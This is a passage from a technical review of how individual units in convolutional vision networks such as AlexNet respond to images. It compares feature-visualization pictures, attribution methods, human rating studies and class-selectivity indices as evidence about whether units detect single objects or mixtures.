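Other architectures are harder to compare. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues warn that a regulariser may suit one network better than another, and that networks of different depths often need different settings to give good pictures. A difference between two sets of pictures may therefore come from the method used to make them.

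The pattern in the convolutional layers also seems to hold in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network. The pictures in Google Research's *Feature Visualization* progress from edges to textures, then to patterns, parts of objects and whole objects. But GoogLeNet has no hidden fully connected layers before its class scores, so it has no equivalent of fc6 or fc7 to check for blends.

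## Are the mixtures in the units or in the pictures?

If the picture made for a unit shows a turtle wearing goggles, the unit may respond to both turtles and divers, or the procedure that made the picture may have combined them. A procedure can also hide a mixture by leaving out a second object that the unit responds to. Nguyen and colleagues checked their own pictures in several ways in 2016, and other researchers have since tested such pictures on people and on newer networks.

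### How a method adds or removes objects

Photographs in ImageNet's beacon class usually show one lighthouse, but the pictures that activation maximization produces for the beacon unit show several, or pieces of several. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because the method changes each pixel separately. Adding another small patch that the unit responds to is an easy way to raise its activation, whereas drawing one coherent object requires distant pixels to change together. When Görgün and colleagues compared methods on recent networks in 2025, most of the established ones still filled the image with repeated patterns, and every method, including their own, had trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

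The ascent can even repeat an object other than the one the unit is for. When Nguyen and colleagues started the ascent for the fishing reel unit from a picture of a fish on grass, it added more fish instead of a reel. Fish often lie next to reels in the training photographs, so they probably do raise the unit's activation, but a picture of many fish is a poor guide to what the unit normally responds to.

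Centre-biased regularisation was their remedy for repetition. They had noticed that very heavy smoothing gives a blurry picture with a single object in the middle, so the procedure starts with such a picture and then sharpens it. A parameter λ sets how close the smoothed picture must stay to the unsmoothed one after each step, so a low λ means heavy smoothing. There are five phases:

1. 150 steps on a canvas of 227×227 pixels, with a step size of 11 and λ = 0.001. This gives the blurry object.
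2. 150 steps on the same picture enlarged to 272×272, with a step size of 6 and λ = 0.08.
3. 150 steps on the picture enlarged again to 327×327, with a step size of 1 and λ = 2.
4. 30 steps on the centre of the canvas only. The procedure uses just the middle 127×127 pixels of the gradient and ignores the rest.
5. 10 steps with the same cropped gradient, but anywhere on the canvas, so that the edges don't look much blurrier than the centre.

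In the first three phases, the network's input window stays close to the middle of the canvas. The shrinking step size makes new objects less likely to form once the first one is there.

The resulting image usually has one central object because the procedure favours one, so it would be weak evidence that a unit responds to only one thing. Suppose a unit responds equally to turtles and divers. If a turtle forms in the first phase, it occupies the centre, and a diver is unlikely to appear in the later phases.

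In their layer-by-layer comparison, Nguyen and colleagues started the pictures of hidden units from averages of photographs and did not use this procedure. When they combined the two methods for class units, the centre bias made no substantial difference, perhaps because an average of ImageNet photographs already has a single object in the middle.

Starting the ascent from an average image can also add a second object to the picture. With the centre bias alone, the picture for the milk can unit showed one can and no surroundings. A table appeared under the can only when the ascent started from an average of 15 milk can photographs. That average contained a blurry brown surface, which the ascent turned into a table, so the table is weak evidence that the unit responds to tables.

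Some methods add variety deliberately, which brings a similar risk. One option in the 2019 survey is to reward the search for moving away from a reference image. The survey leaves open how far apart the two pictures should be and how to measure the distance. If the required distance is large enough, the search has to produce a second kind of picture even for a unit with only one facet. Another option is to activate two units at once. Activating a bird unit with an apron unit produces a different bird than activating it with a candle unit, but the researcher has chosen the second object.

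### Starting the ascent from different images

Averaging might create blends directly. An average of 15 photographs contains a faint version of each, and the ascent could bring out several of them together. If the 15 included turtles and divers, the result might well be a turtle with goggles.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this with pairs of photographs from different clusters of the same class. For each pair, they made a series of eight intermediate images that changed gradually from one photograph to the other, then ran the ascent from each image in the series. For the ostrich unit, one photograph showed a large head against a blue sky and the other showed distant ostriches on a grassy plain. The ascent produced one type of picture or the other, not a hybrid. It kept the colours and general layout of the starting image but redrew the birds, often changing their number. For the fishing reel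 unit, it produced either a fisherman against water and sky or a fish on grass, except that two starting images near the fisherman's end of the series unexpectedly led to a close-up of a reel.

When the ascent started from an average of 15 photographs, the resulting image resembled the starting image even less. The ascent often produced a smaller cheeseburger or milk can that did not match the outlines remaining in the average.

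So averaging two images does not by itself produce a blend. But all of these examples come from class units, and the two photographs always belonged to the same class. The blends are in fc6, and the paper describes no such series between a turtle and a diver for a unit in that layer.

The best evidence that the hidden units themselves mix objects comes from starting images that contain neither part of the blend. The ascent for unit 22 of fc6 produced the turtle with goggles even when it started from averages of faces or cars, so the blend can't come entirely from clusters that mix turtles with divers.

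The invented turtle-and-diver units illustrate a possible explanation. The unit t + d has a derivative of 1 with respect to both t and d, so the ascent adds both a turtle and a diver from any starting point. The unit max(t, d) has a positive derivative only with respect to the larger value, so a start with t = 0.6 and d = 0.4 leads to a turtle alone, and a start with t = 0.4 and d = 0.6 leads to a diver alone. The ostrich unit, with its two facets, behaved like max(t, d), while unit 22 behaved more like t + d.

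That still doesn't show that unit 22 is a true mixture. Once t + d exceeds 1, the unit max(0, t + d − 1) also has a derivative of 1 for both objects, although it responds to neither one alone. A unit that responds to a single feature shared by turtles and goggles would also make every starting image converge towards one picture. Convergence shows only that the blend doesn't depend on the starting image.

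Nguyen and colleagues also tried to keep the ascent near its starting point by penalising pictures whose fc7 codes moved away from the code of the average picture it started from. This might have revealed more facets, but their first experiments showed no improvement.

### Tracing the activation back to the photograph

The real photographs that activate unit 22 include sharks, bells, faces and trucks as well as turtles and divers. This list doesn't prove that the unit responds to several objects either, because the photographs may share something that is easy to overlook. To check, we need to know which pixels in each photograph cause the activation. Nguyen and colleagues tried two methods, deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation.

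*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014) used deconvolution to project a single activation back to the pixels. As the network processes a photograph, the method records which position had the largest activation in each pooling window. It then sets every activation in the unit's layer to zero except the chosen one, and works down layer by layer to the pixels. At each pooling step, it puts each value back at the recorded position. It replaces negative values with zero, then applies the layer's weights in reverse, so that each value spreads over the inputs it came from.

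Layer-wise relevance propagation also works downwards, but it divides the activation among the inputs according to how much each contributed. In the method's simplest form, an input's share is its value times its weight. For the small unit with inputs 2, 1 and 3, weights 0.5, −1 and 1, and an activation of 3, the shares are 1, −1 and 3, which add up to the activation. Deconvolution instead multiplies the activation by the weights, which gives 1.5, −3 and 3, and the next step sets the −3 to zero. If the first input had been 0, relevance propagation would have given it a share of zero, but deconvolution would still have passed a positive value back to it.

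Both methods can reveal a shared feature that is hard to spot in the photographs. Zeiler and Fergus looked at the nine patches that most activated one channel in the last convolutional layer of a network similar to AlexNet. The patches seemed to have little in common, but deconvolution showed that the channel was responding to the grass behind the objects. Someone who saw only the patches might have called the channel a mixed unit. Zeiler and Fergus also checked deconvolution for some channels by sliding a grey square over the photographs. A channel's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region that deconvolution had picked out.

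Görgün and colleagues give a similar example for relevance propagation in ResNet50. They traced a unit that detects an ear back to two channels in an earlier layer. One channel was active on the ears and the other on the background, but only the ears were relevant to the unit.

For unit 22, neither method gave a clear answer. The deconvolution images were so noisy that Nguyen and colleagues could not tell which regions mattered. The relevance maps highlighted the outlines of turtles, sharks and divers, but also those of a metal bell, human heads and car wheels. Three readings remained open:

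- The unit may be a true mixture that responds to several unrelated kinds of object.
- It may be part of a distributed code, in which case its activation means little without those of many other units.
- It may respond to one plain feature, such as a curved outline that looks vaguely like goggles and occurs at different sizes in most of the photographs.

A relevance map can't distinguish between these readings, because it shows where the relevant pixels are but not which of their properties matter. If the map highlights a turtle's outline, the unit could equally be responding to turtles or to anything round. The grass was an easier case because the relevant region contained no object.

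A unit can respond to a true mixture of objects and also take part in a distributed code, although Nguyen and colleagues call the distributed code a "mutually exclusive" alternative. In the code where each of four units is active for three of six objects, every unit responds to unrelated objects because it takes part in a distributed code. A response to the plain outline would be a competing explanation, and it is easy to test. One could show the network empty circles and goggle shapes, or photographs of turtles with the outline covered up. If the shapes alone activated unit 22 as strongly as a turtle does, "something round" would be a better description than "turtles and divers". The paper reports no such test.

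### What people saw in the pictures

The 2016 observations rest on what a few researchers saw in units they had picked. In 2020, Gale and colleagues, who included Anh Nguyen, had many people look at the pictures for thousands of units. For each unit they made 100 pictures with the later, sampling version of the image generator and arranged them in a 10×10 panel. They produced 3,299 panels, covering all 256 channels in conv5, a random half of the units in fc6, and all but five of the 1,000 units in fc8. (They left out the five by mistake.)

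The panels were divided into 64 lists of 51 or 52, each with the same proportions of the three layers. Five people rated each of 51 lists, and six people rated each of the other 13, which makes 333 raters if nobody rated two lists. Raters had to decide whether they could identify "multiple examples of an everyday object, place or animal". Anyone who answered yes had to name it in simple terms, such as "fish" rather than "goldfish". Practice panels made clear that a shared colour, shape or texture counted as a no.

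| Layer | Panels | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Agreed name matches the unit's top image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 256 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| fc6 | 2,048 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| fc8 | 995 | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

The last column covers only the units in the column before it. The matching was lenient, since "beer", "glass" and "drink" all counted as the same answer.

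The percentages for conv5 and fc6 are nearly the same. At the 80% criterion they differ by 1.2 points, which could easily be due to chance, since the standard errors are 1.3 points for conv5 and 0.4 for fc6. If typical conv5 units detected single objects and typical fc6 units blended different ones, many more conv5 panels than fc6 panels should have shown a recognisable object. Only about 11 of the 256 conv5 channels reached the 80% mark, so the clear single objects in the published conv5 pictures look like a selection of the best cases.

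The experiment does not refute the narrower claim about the number of objects, because nobody asked the raters to count them. A rater could correctly answer yes to a panel with 50 turtles and 50 divers, since it contains multiple examples of an everyday animal. A rater who noticed the turtle in 100 blends of a turtle and a diver could also answer yes. But a conv5 channel that responds only to a curved edge or a patch of fur would get a no, even though its response isn't mixed.

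Training assigned each fc8 unit a single class, yet about 41% of these units fell short of the 80% mark, so the pictures can fail to show a unit's object even when it has one. Some of the failures in the hidden layers must also come from the generator. But if hidden units were as closely tied to one kind of object as class units are, and the generator worked equally well for them, around 59% should have passed, and only 3% or 4% did. This large gap suggests that most units in conv5 and fc6 don't correspond to any everyday object.

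The few hidden units that passed probably didn't do so by chance. If raters had said yes at random to a fifth of the panels, fewer than 1% of units would have reached the 80% mark. For example, all the raters saw dogs in the panel for conv5 channel 183, whose top image was a flat-coated retriever. For fc6 unit 319, raters answered "green peppers" or "apples", and the top image was a Granny Smith apple. Gale and colleagues counted those two answers as agreement, but it's debatable whether a unit that responds to both has two facets or is slightly mixed.

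Even when raters agreed on a name, the name matched the class of the unit's top image for only about a third of the conv5 channels and a quarter of the fc6 units. Some mismatches are expected because ImageNet has no class for things such as faces. In other cases, the pictures may have given raters a clear but wrong impression.

### Tests on newer networks

A picture could also mislead by activating its unit in a way that no photograph does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (*Don't trust your eyes*, 2023) checked this in an ordinary GoogLeNet. They made pictures for the class units and compared the pictures' activations in every earlier layer with those of photographs of the same class. On their similarity scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of two different classes.

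The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In these layers, the activations for a picture made for a cat class were no more like those for photographs of cats than like those for photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas. The similarity rose in the last third. The picture and the photographs thus activate the same class unit, but largely through different units in earlier layers.

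Geirhos and colleagues chose class units because the right answer is known for them. They did not test hidden units or AlexNet, so we don't know whether the turtle with goggles activates unit 22 in the same way as a photograph of a turtle. One could easily adapt their check by comparing the conv5 activations for the synthetic picture with those for the turtles, divers and bells.

They also altered one layer of a ResNet-50 so that all 512 of its channels produced nearly the same picture, while the network's accuracy on real photographs did not change. This worked because synthetic pictures activate units much more strongly than photographs do. The added parts of the network were inactive at the activation levels that photographs produce and switched on only above that range. Nobody suspects that AlexNet was altered this way, but the example shows that two units with the same picture may respond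 to quite different photographs.

Suppose we know which images activate a unit most and least, and both activations. Geirhos and colleagues then proved that, without strong further assumptions about the unit, no rule for predicting its activation on other images is guaranteed to do better than always guessing halfway between the two extremes. For example, take two of the invented units, max(t, d) and max(0, t + d − 1), where t and d range from 0 to 1. Both reach their maximum of 1 for a turtle with a diver and their minimum of 0 for an image with neither. For a lone turtle, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0, so someone who knows only the extremes can't guarantee a smaller error than by guessing 0.5.

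In practice, pictures do help people a little. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured this for 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, either all real or all synthetic. They then had to say which of two new photographs activated the unit more strongly. Guessing would give 50%. With real images, people were right about 80% of the time. With synthetic pictures they did worse in every network for which the researchers had made them. (The two vision transformers had none, for lack of an accepted method.)

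That was the easiest version of the task, because the new photographs came from the very top and bottom of the unit's range. In two networks, the researchers then chose less extreme photographs, with the stronger one at about the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Scores fell sharply with real images and almost to 50% with synthetic pictures. Mixed units would produce this drop if the top images showed one kind of object and other kinds appeared further down. Zimmermann and colleagues think that units behave the same way for the less extreme photographs as for the top ones, because the activations form a single peak that tapers off smoothly. But two kinds of object with overlapping activations could also form a single peak, so the smooth shape does not rule out mixtures.

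Even the 80% overstates how much people learned from the strongly activating images. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task for two of the networks but replaced those images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could do this by elimination. For example, if the least activating images all show corn, the photograph of corn is probably the wrong choice.

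Colin and colleagues therefore designed a task that participants couldn't solve by eliminating a wrong photograph. They also tested features found by sparse autoencoders instead of single units. Participants saw a synthetic picture of a feature together with nine real images and maps of where the feature was active. They then either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature, or described the feature in words and rated their confidence. Among six vision transformers, DINOv2 received the highest confidence ratings but the lowest score for clicking in the right place, and participants' descriptions of its features agreed least with each other. Since participants saw all three kinds of evidence together, it is unclear from this experiment how much the synthetic pictures contributed to this false confidence.

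## How selective are units when they are tested on real images?

Labelled photographs allow a more systematic check than synthetic pictures do. A researcher runs thousands of them through the network, records each unit's activations, and calculates how closely those activations follow one class. The result is a single number per unit, called a selectivity index, so the researcher can cover whole layers instead of picking examples by hand. But there are several such indices, and the same AlexNet unit can score close to the maximum on one and close to zero on another.

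### Indices that compare averages

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, calculated each unit's average activation for each class and combined the averages into a category selectivity index:

(R_max − R_others) / (R_max + R_others)

R_max is the average for the class that activates the unit most, and R_others is the average over all the other classes. The index is 1 if only one class activates the unit and 0 if all classes activate it equally. Gale and colleagues used the same formula in their 2020 comparison and called it class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS).

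Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 for every photograph in 30 of the 1,000 classes and 0 for all the rest. Then R_max is 1, R_others is 29/999 = 0.029, and the index is 0.971/1.029 = 0.94. The unit has no preference among its 30 classes, which could be entirely unrelated, yet its index is high enough to look like a strong preference for one class. The index is high because R_others averages the other 29 strong responses with 970 zeros. For a unit that responds equally to k of 1,000 classes and not to the rest, the index is (1000 − k)/(998 + k). A unit that responds equally to scuba divers and one species of turtle, and to nothing else, scores 0.998.

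The index can also be low for a unit that most people would call selective. About 120 of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, and a unit that responded equally to all of them and to nothing else would score 0.79. It would rank well below the unit that responds to 30 unrelated classes, although it responds to only one kind of animal.

Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, constructed two more cases in which the index is misleading. If a unit responds to only one photograph of a goldfinch and to nothing else, including other goldfinches, its index for goldfinches is 1. But if every goldfinch photograph produces an activation of 0.9 and every other photograph produces 0.8, the index is only 0.1/1.7 = 0.06, even though the activation separates goldfinches from everything else perfectly.

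Kanda and colleagues also measured sparseness, which doesn't use the labels at all. For N photographs with activations r₁ to r_N, it is

(1 − (Σr)² / (N Σr²)) / (1 − 1/N)

If a unit responds equally to a fraction p of the photographs, its sparseness is almost exactly 1 − p, so the unit that responds to 30 classes scores 0.97. A unit that responded to a random 3% of the photographs would score the same. Sparseness therefore measures how rarely a unit responds, not whether the photographs that activate it have anything in common.

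These formulas take one activation per photograph, but a convolutional channel has many. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, averaged them over all positions. With this method, a strong response to a small object can count for less than a weak response to a background texture. For example, a conv5 channel with an activation of 10 at one of its 169 positions and 0 elsewhere has an average of 0.06, less than a channel with an activation of 0.1 everywhere. Leavitt and Morcos also point out that a unit with some information about many classes gets a low index, so a low index does not mean the unit is uninformative.

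### Indices that rank the photographs

Precision is the share of the 60 photographs that activate a unit most strongly that belong to the most common class among them. Zhou and colleagues, who used it first, had people judge what the relevant part of each photograph showed, and they called a unit an object detector if more than 75% showed the same thing. Gale and colleagues used ImageNet's labels instead. A channel that responds to human faces could pass the original test but would do badly on the label-based one, because its top photographs would belong to many different classes. Both versions leave out every photograph below the top 60, including most members of the preferred class.

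A unit's recall at perfect precision is calculated by ranking photographs by how strongly they activate the unit. It is the fraction of the top photograph's class that ranks above the first photograph from any other class. A unit that scores 1 is local in the strict sense. Because a single photograph from another class near the top can reduce the score to almost zero, Gale and colleagues also calculated a version that allows 5% of photographs to come from other classes.

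Maximum informedness uses the whole ranking. For a given class and threshold, informedness is

recall + specificity − 1

Recall here is the share of a class's photographs that activate the unit above the threshold, and specificity is the share of all other photographs that activate it below the threshold. A unit's score is the highest value of the measure across all classes and thresholds. A unit that cannot tell classes apart scores about 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

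The table shows these measures for four invented units, assuming 1,000 classes with 1,000 photographs each. Every activation not mentioned is 0, and photographs with equal activations are in random order.

| Invented unit | Category index or CCMAS | Sparseness | Precision, top 60 | Recall at perfect precision | Maximum informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class at 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
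| One dog breed at 10, one flower at 8 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two classes at 10 | 0.998 | 0.998 | about 0.5 | about 0 | 0.999 |
| Thirty classes at 10 | 0.94 | 0.97 | about 0.1 | about 0 | 0.97 |

The unit that responds to a dog and a flower is mixed, yet it scores almost perfectly on every measure and even counts as local under the strict definition. Gale and colleagues raise this problem, noting that some versions of the grandmother cell respond to several categories, one of them more than the rest. A high score on any of these measures therefore can't rule out a mixed unit. Low precision is better evidence that a unit is mixed, provided that the classes among the top photographs are unrelated.

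### Selectivity in AlexNet's last hidden layers

Gale and colleagues applied most of these measures to a random sample of AlexNet's units: 233 of the 256 channels in conv5, 2,738 of the 4,096 units in fc6 and 2,239 of those in fc7. They ran all roughly 1.3 million training photographs through the network and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. Excluding the misclassified photographs probably makes the units look more selective than they are, since those photographs are likely to activate the wrong units.

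None of these units is local. The highest recall at perfect precision was only 0.08, for unit 255 of fc7, which prefers monarch butterflies. About 100 monarch photographs activate it more strongly than any photograph of something else, but the other 92% of the class rank below at least one non-monarch photograph. The unit also has a precision of 0.97 and a CCMAS of 0.9, so anyone who calculated only those two measures would call it a monarch detector.

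Such high scores for precision were rare. In fc7, only 14 of the 2,239 units had a precision above 0.9, but 1,487 had a CCMAS above 0.9. The 2019 version of the study, which used the top 100 photographs for precision, gives averages for each layer:

| | conv5 | fc6 | fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean precision, top 100 | 9.6% | 12.1% | 15.4% |
| Mean CCMAS, preferred class | 0.491 | 0.844 | 0.848 |
| Mean CCMAS, second class | 0.464 | 0.821 | 0.831 |
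| Mean recall at perfect precision | under 0.25% | under 0.25% | under 0.25% |

If the most common class supplies only 12 of a unit's top 100 photographs, the 100 must come from at least nine classes. In a random 100 photographs, however, the most common class would usually supply only two. The responses of a typical fc6 unit are therefore related to class, but the unit is not strongly selective for any one class.

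The row for the second class supports the same conclusion. A CCMAS of 0.844 means that the preferred class activates the unit about 12 times as strongly as the average for everything else, and 0.821 means about 10 times. So a unit with these average scores responds almost as strongly to its second class as to its preferred class. The two classes may be similar, such as two breeds of spaniel.

Unit 0 of fc7 is not selective for a single class. Its CCMAS is 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chain saws, yet the most common class among its top 100 photographs is the orangutan, with 14 of them. This is about as clear a sign as class labels can give that a unit responds to several classes. But photographs of all three often contain trees or other greenery, and the unit may be responding to that.

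A unit can distinguish its class from most other photographs even when its recall at perfect precision is very low. Units in fc8 also averaged only about 5% on this measure, and the goldfinch unit, one of the best, reached 8.4%. Yet almost all goldfinches activate that unit more than most other photographs do. The softmax step then raises its recall to 95.2%. Gale and colleagues don't explain the jump, but it follows from their use of only correctly classified photographs. In a correctly classified photograph of anything else, some other class has a higher probability than "goldfinch", so the probability of "goldfinch" is below one half. Every goldfinch with a probability above one half therefore ranks ahead of all other photographs.

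A hidden unit could therefore be strongly tied to a class and still score 5%. But the hidden units' average score was less than a twentieth of the fc8 units' average, and that large difference still needs explaining even if the measure is too strict.

### A unit that prefers monarch butterflies

The selectivity measures differ for unit 1199 of fc6. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show monarch butterflies. This is a precision of 0.98, which makes the unit a monarch detector by Zhou and colleagues' threshold of 75%. Its CCMAS is 0.92 and its maximum informedness is 0.82.

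The network classified 1,241 photographs of monarchs correctly, so the 59 in the top 60 are less than 5% of them. The activations for the others are spread over the unit's whole range. The highest activation for a monarch is 95, the average is 39, and the most common is 0, although only 72 monarchs (5.8%) have that value.

The proportion of monarchs falls gradually further down the ranking. Among the top 100 photographs, 95 are monarchs, but of the roughly 120,000 photographs that give the unit an activation above zero, fewer than 1,200 (about 1%) are monarchs. Any activation threshold low enough to include most of the monarchs also includes tens of thousands of photographs of other things.

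The unit is still quite informative about monarchs, since about 94% of monarch photographs activate it, compared with about 17% of all photographs. Gale and colleagues conclude that it responds to some unknown feature that is more frequent in monarchs than in other classes, which may be the best description the data allow. To decide whether it is also a mixed unit, we would need to know which classes the other photographs that activate it belong to. If they were spread thinly over hundreds of classes, the likely cause would be a common feature, such as an orange and black pattern. Hundreds of photographs from each of a few unrelated classes would suggest a mixed unit.

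The highest unit scores for informedness and for recall at perfect precision are also for monarchs. This class is unusually easy for AlexNet, which recognised about 95% of the monarch training photographs, compared with a little over half of all photographs. Monarchs also look much alike, so a unit that responds to one visual pattern can respond to many of them. A hidden unit is much less likely to score highly for a class like "grocery store", whose photographs show very different things.

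High average activations were misleading in other networks too. Gale and colleagues examined three channels, in GoogLeNet and the 16-layer network VGG-16, that other researchers had labelled bus detectors because the channels' activity overlapped with the buses in photographs. One had an average activation of 72.5 for buses and 22.8 for everything else, but its precision for buses was 0, so none of the photographs that activated it most were of buses. The other two had precisions of 0.27 and 0.53.

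### False alarms and rare classes

Gale and colleagues' strongest argument against calling any of these units object detectors relies on a misleading figure, a false-alarm rate of 96% or more for every unit.

They define the false-alarm rate as the share of photographs outside the class that are above the threshold. Specificity is 1 minus this rate, so

informedness = recall − false-alarm rate

The highest informedness in their sample is 0.91. Informedness is recall minus the false-alarm rate, and recall can't exceed 1, so this unit's false-alarm rate can't exceed 9%. Yet they report a rate of over 99% for it, which they explain as the share of photographs above the threshold that don't show monarchs. This is a different quantity from the false-alarm rate they defined.

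The two differ so much because monarchs are rare. Only 1,241 of the 721,536 photographs show one, about 1 in 580. A false-alarm rate of 0.09 would put nearly 65,000 other photographs above the threshold, and even if every monarch were there too, about 98% of the photographs above it would show something else. A test for a rare disease has the same problem, since most positive results can come from healthy people even when the test is good. (The arithmetic also means that "over 99%" is slightly too high for this unit, because 98% is the most that an informedness of 0.91 allows. For unit 1199 of fc6, which can't pick out the 72 monarchs with an activation of 0, the limit is just under 99%.)

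The unit has an informedness of 0.91 but a false-alarm rate of 99%. If half the photographs showed monarchs, a threshold on its activation would still sort more than 95% of the photographs correctly.

Still, the network was trained to pick one class out of 1,000, so every class is rare in its task. Gale and colleagues suggest that a reasonable object detector should have a threshold at which it responds to most of the class, and responds to the class more often than to everything else combined. For monarchs, that requires a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 580, or 0.17%. None of the units came near this, so Gale and colleagues' conclusion that AlexNet's hidden units are poor detectors on their own holds. But the 99% rate is a poor measure of how strongly a unit prefers monarchs, and it should not count as evidence that the unit is mixed.

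### Selectivity from layer to layer

Kanda and colleagues tested AlexNet's units on 5,000 held-out photographs, the five in each class that the network recognised best. The median category index was 0.90 in fc6 and 0.91 in fc7, and the median sparseness was 0.90 in both. Units in conv1 to conv4 scored much lower on both measures.

A unit would score 0.90 under the formula for k classes if it responded equally to about 54 of the 1,000 classes and not at all to the rest. Real units respond more strongly to some classes than to others, but at an index of 0.90, R_others is always about 5% of R_max. The responses to the other 999 classes therefore add up to more than 50 times the response to the preferred class, which accounts for less than 2% of the unit's total activation.

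Kanda and colleagues show a unit with an index of 0.96 as an example of high selectivity, but a unit that responded equally to 21 classes would score at least as high. Their example of a non-selective unit scores 0.71, which is equivalent to responding equally to 170 classes. They acknowledge that this unit is non-selective only by comparison.

With five photographs per class, chance also raises the index. If a unit responds equally to a random 1% of the photographs, whatever they show, one of the 1,000 classes will probably have two of those photographs among its five. R_max is then 0.4, R_others is about 0.01, and the index is 0.95. If no class has more than one of them, the index is still 0.91.

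But chance alone probably doesn't explain the medians in fc6 and fc7. A sparseness of 0.90 corresponds to a unit that responds to about 10% of the photographs. If those photographs were random, the unit would usually respond to three or four of the five in its best class, and the index would be between 0.71 and 0.78. The measured index of 0.90 suggests that the units' responses depend partly on the class.

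The low scores in the early layers are expected, since almost every photograph contains edges. The jump from conv5 to fc6 is harder to interpret. In Gale and colleagues' averages, CCMAS rises from 0.49 to 0.84, but precision rises only from 9.6% to 12.1%. If fc6 units had a much stronger preference for one class, that class should also dominate their top photographs. A likelier reason for the jump is that fc6 units are inactive for more photographs, which lowers the average activation for the other classes. A conv5 channel can respond at any of 169 positions, while an fc6 unit has a single activation for the whole photograph.

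Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, found a similar rise within the convolutional layers of VGG-M, a network with the same number of convolutional and fully connected layers as AlexNet. Their index counts the classes, M, among a unit's top 100 images:

(100 − M) / 99

The class selectivity score is 1 if all of a channel's top 100 images belong to one class and 0 if each belongs to a different class. The shallow layers generally showed no class selectivity, though the paper mentions a conv2 channel for digital clocks. In conv3, about 5% of the channels were quite selective. In conv5, more than half scored above 0.6, meaning their top 100 images came from fewer than about 40 classes, and 20% had images from fewer than 20 classes.

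Rafegas and colleagues call a channel very selective if its images come from fewer than 40 of the 1,000 classes. This does little to settle whether the channel responds to one object or several, because the index is the same for 40 breeds of dog, which are a single kind of object, as for 40 unrelated classes. The index also doesn't reflect how the images are distributed across those classes. A channel with 61 ladybird images and one image from each of 39 other classes gets the same score as one with two or three images from each of 40 classes.

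Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) later extended such measurements to a deeper network in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet ten times and tracked the average selectivity index in each of its four blocks of layers. Selectivity rose sharply in every block during the first pass through the training photographs. It fell again over the next few passes in the first three blocks but stayed high to the end of training in the last block. Selectivity also varied within blocks, increasing with depth in the last two and decreasing with depth in the first.

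ResNet-50 has no hidden fully connected layers, and its most selective units are the convolutional ones near the output. A layer's closeness to the class scores therefore seems to matter for selectivity, whether or not the layer is fully connected. Position alone does not determine selectivity, however, since the same layers' selectivity scores rose sharply early in training and were much higher after a few passes than at the end.

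Whether measured selectivity rises with depth can depend on the index used. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four measures of selectivity for faces in a VGG-16 network trained to recognise both faces and objects. One of them, the face selectivity index, counted a unit as selective if it responded about twice as strongly to faces as to other things, and it classed up to 20% of the units in a layer as selective for faces. The other three also take the spread of the activations into account, and they classed at most 3% as selective. Only the face selectivity index rose clearly from layer to layer.

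When Lado and Dobs measured whole channels instead of single units, the ranking of the measures changed, and one of the stricter measures found the most selective channels, up to 35%. Averaging a channel's activations over positions also produced fewer selective channels than taking the maximum. This matters for any comparison between conv5 and fc6, because only the convolutional layer requires such a choice. The size of the rise in selectivity in AlexNet is uncertain, because those results depend heavily on an index that compares averages, much like the face selectivity index. The small increase in precision is better evidence that selectivity rises at all.

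### High scores and blended pictures

An index of 0.90 is compatible with a picture that blends a turtle with a diver. If a typical fc6 unit is as selective as one that responds equally to 54 classes, those classes could include turtles, divers, bells and trucks. The index is high because the unit does not respond to most of the other classes.

On every measure that Gale and colleagues averaged by layer in 2019, units in fc6 and fc7 were at least slightly more selective for a single class than channels in conv5. This contradicts a simple reading of the pictures, in which convolutional units are selective and hidden fully connected units are not.

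Part of the conflict comes from the labels. A conv5 channel that responds only to eyes, like a unit for wheels, gets a low score on all the class-based measures, although its picture would show one centred thing. An fc6 unit that responds to five unrelated classes could get a much higher score and a blended picture. Class labels are therefore a poor test of whether convolutional channels respond to one object, but a fairer test for units in fc6 and fc7, which more plausibly respond to whole objects.

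The units whose pictures people found easiest to name also didn't have high scores. In the rating experiment, most hidden units with recognisable pictures had a recall at perfect precision well below 1%. For conv5, the name raters agreed on never matched the class with the highest average activation, and for fc6 it matched for only 19% of the units.

Channel 183 of conv5 is one of the mismatches. All the raters identified its pictures as dogs, but the class with the highest average activation is "monitor". This would happen if the channel responded moderately to most monitors and very strongly to some dogs. If so, the channel is mixed, but its pictures show only the dogs.

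## Do convolutional layers contain object detectors, mixed units or both?

ImageNet has no class for eyes, legs or grass, so its labels miss much of what a convolutional channel may respond to. Some researchers instead asked people to describe in their own words what a channel's top images had in common. Others used a program to compare each channel's activation map with images in which people had labelled the pixels. Both groups found many channels that seem to respond to one kind of object or part, but a mixed unit can also meet their criteria.

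### Objects in a network trained on scenes

Zhou and colleagues compared two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one trained on ImageNet and the other trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The scene network's training labels did not identify any objects.

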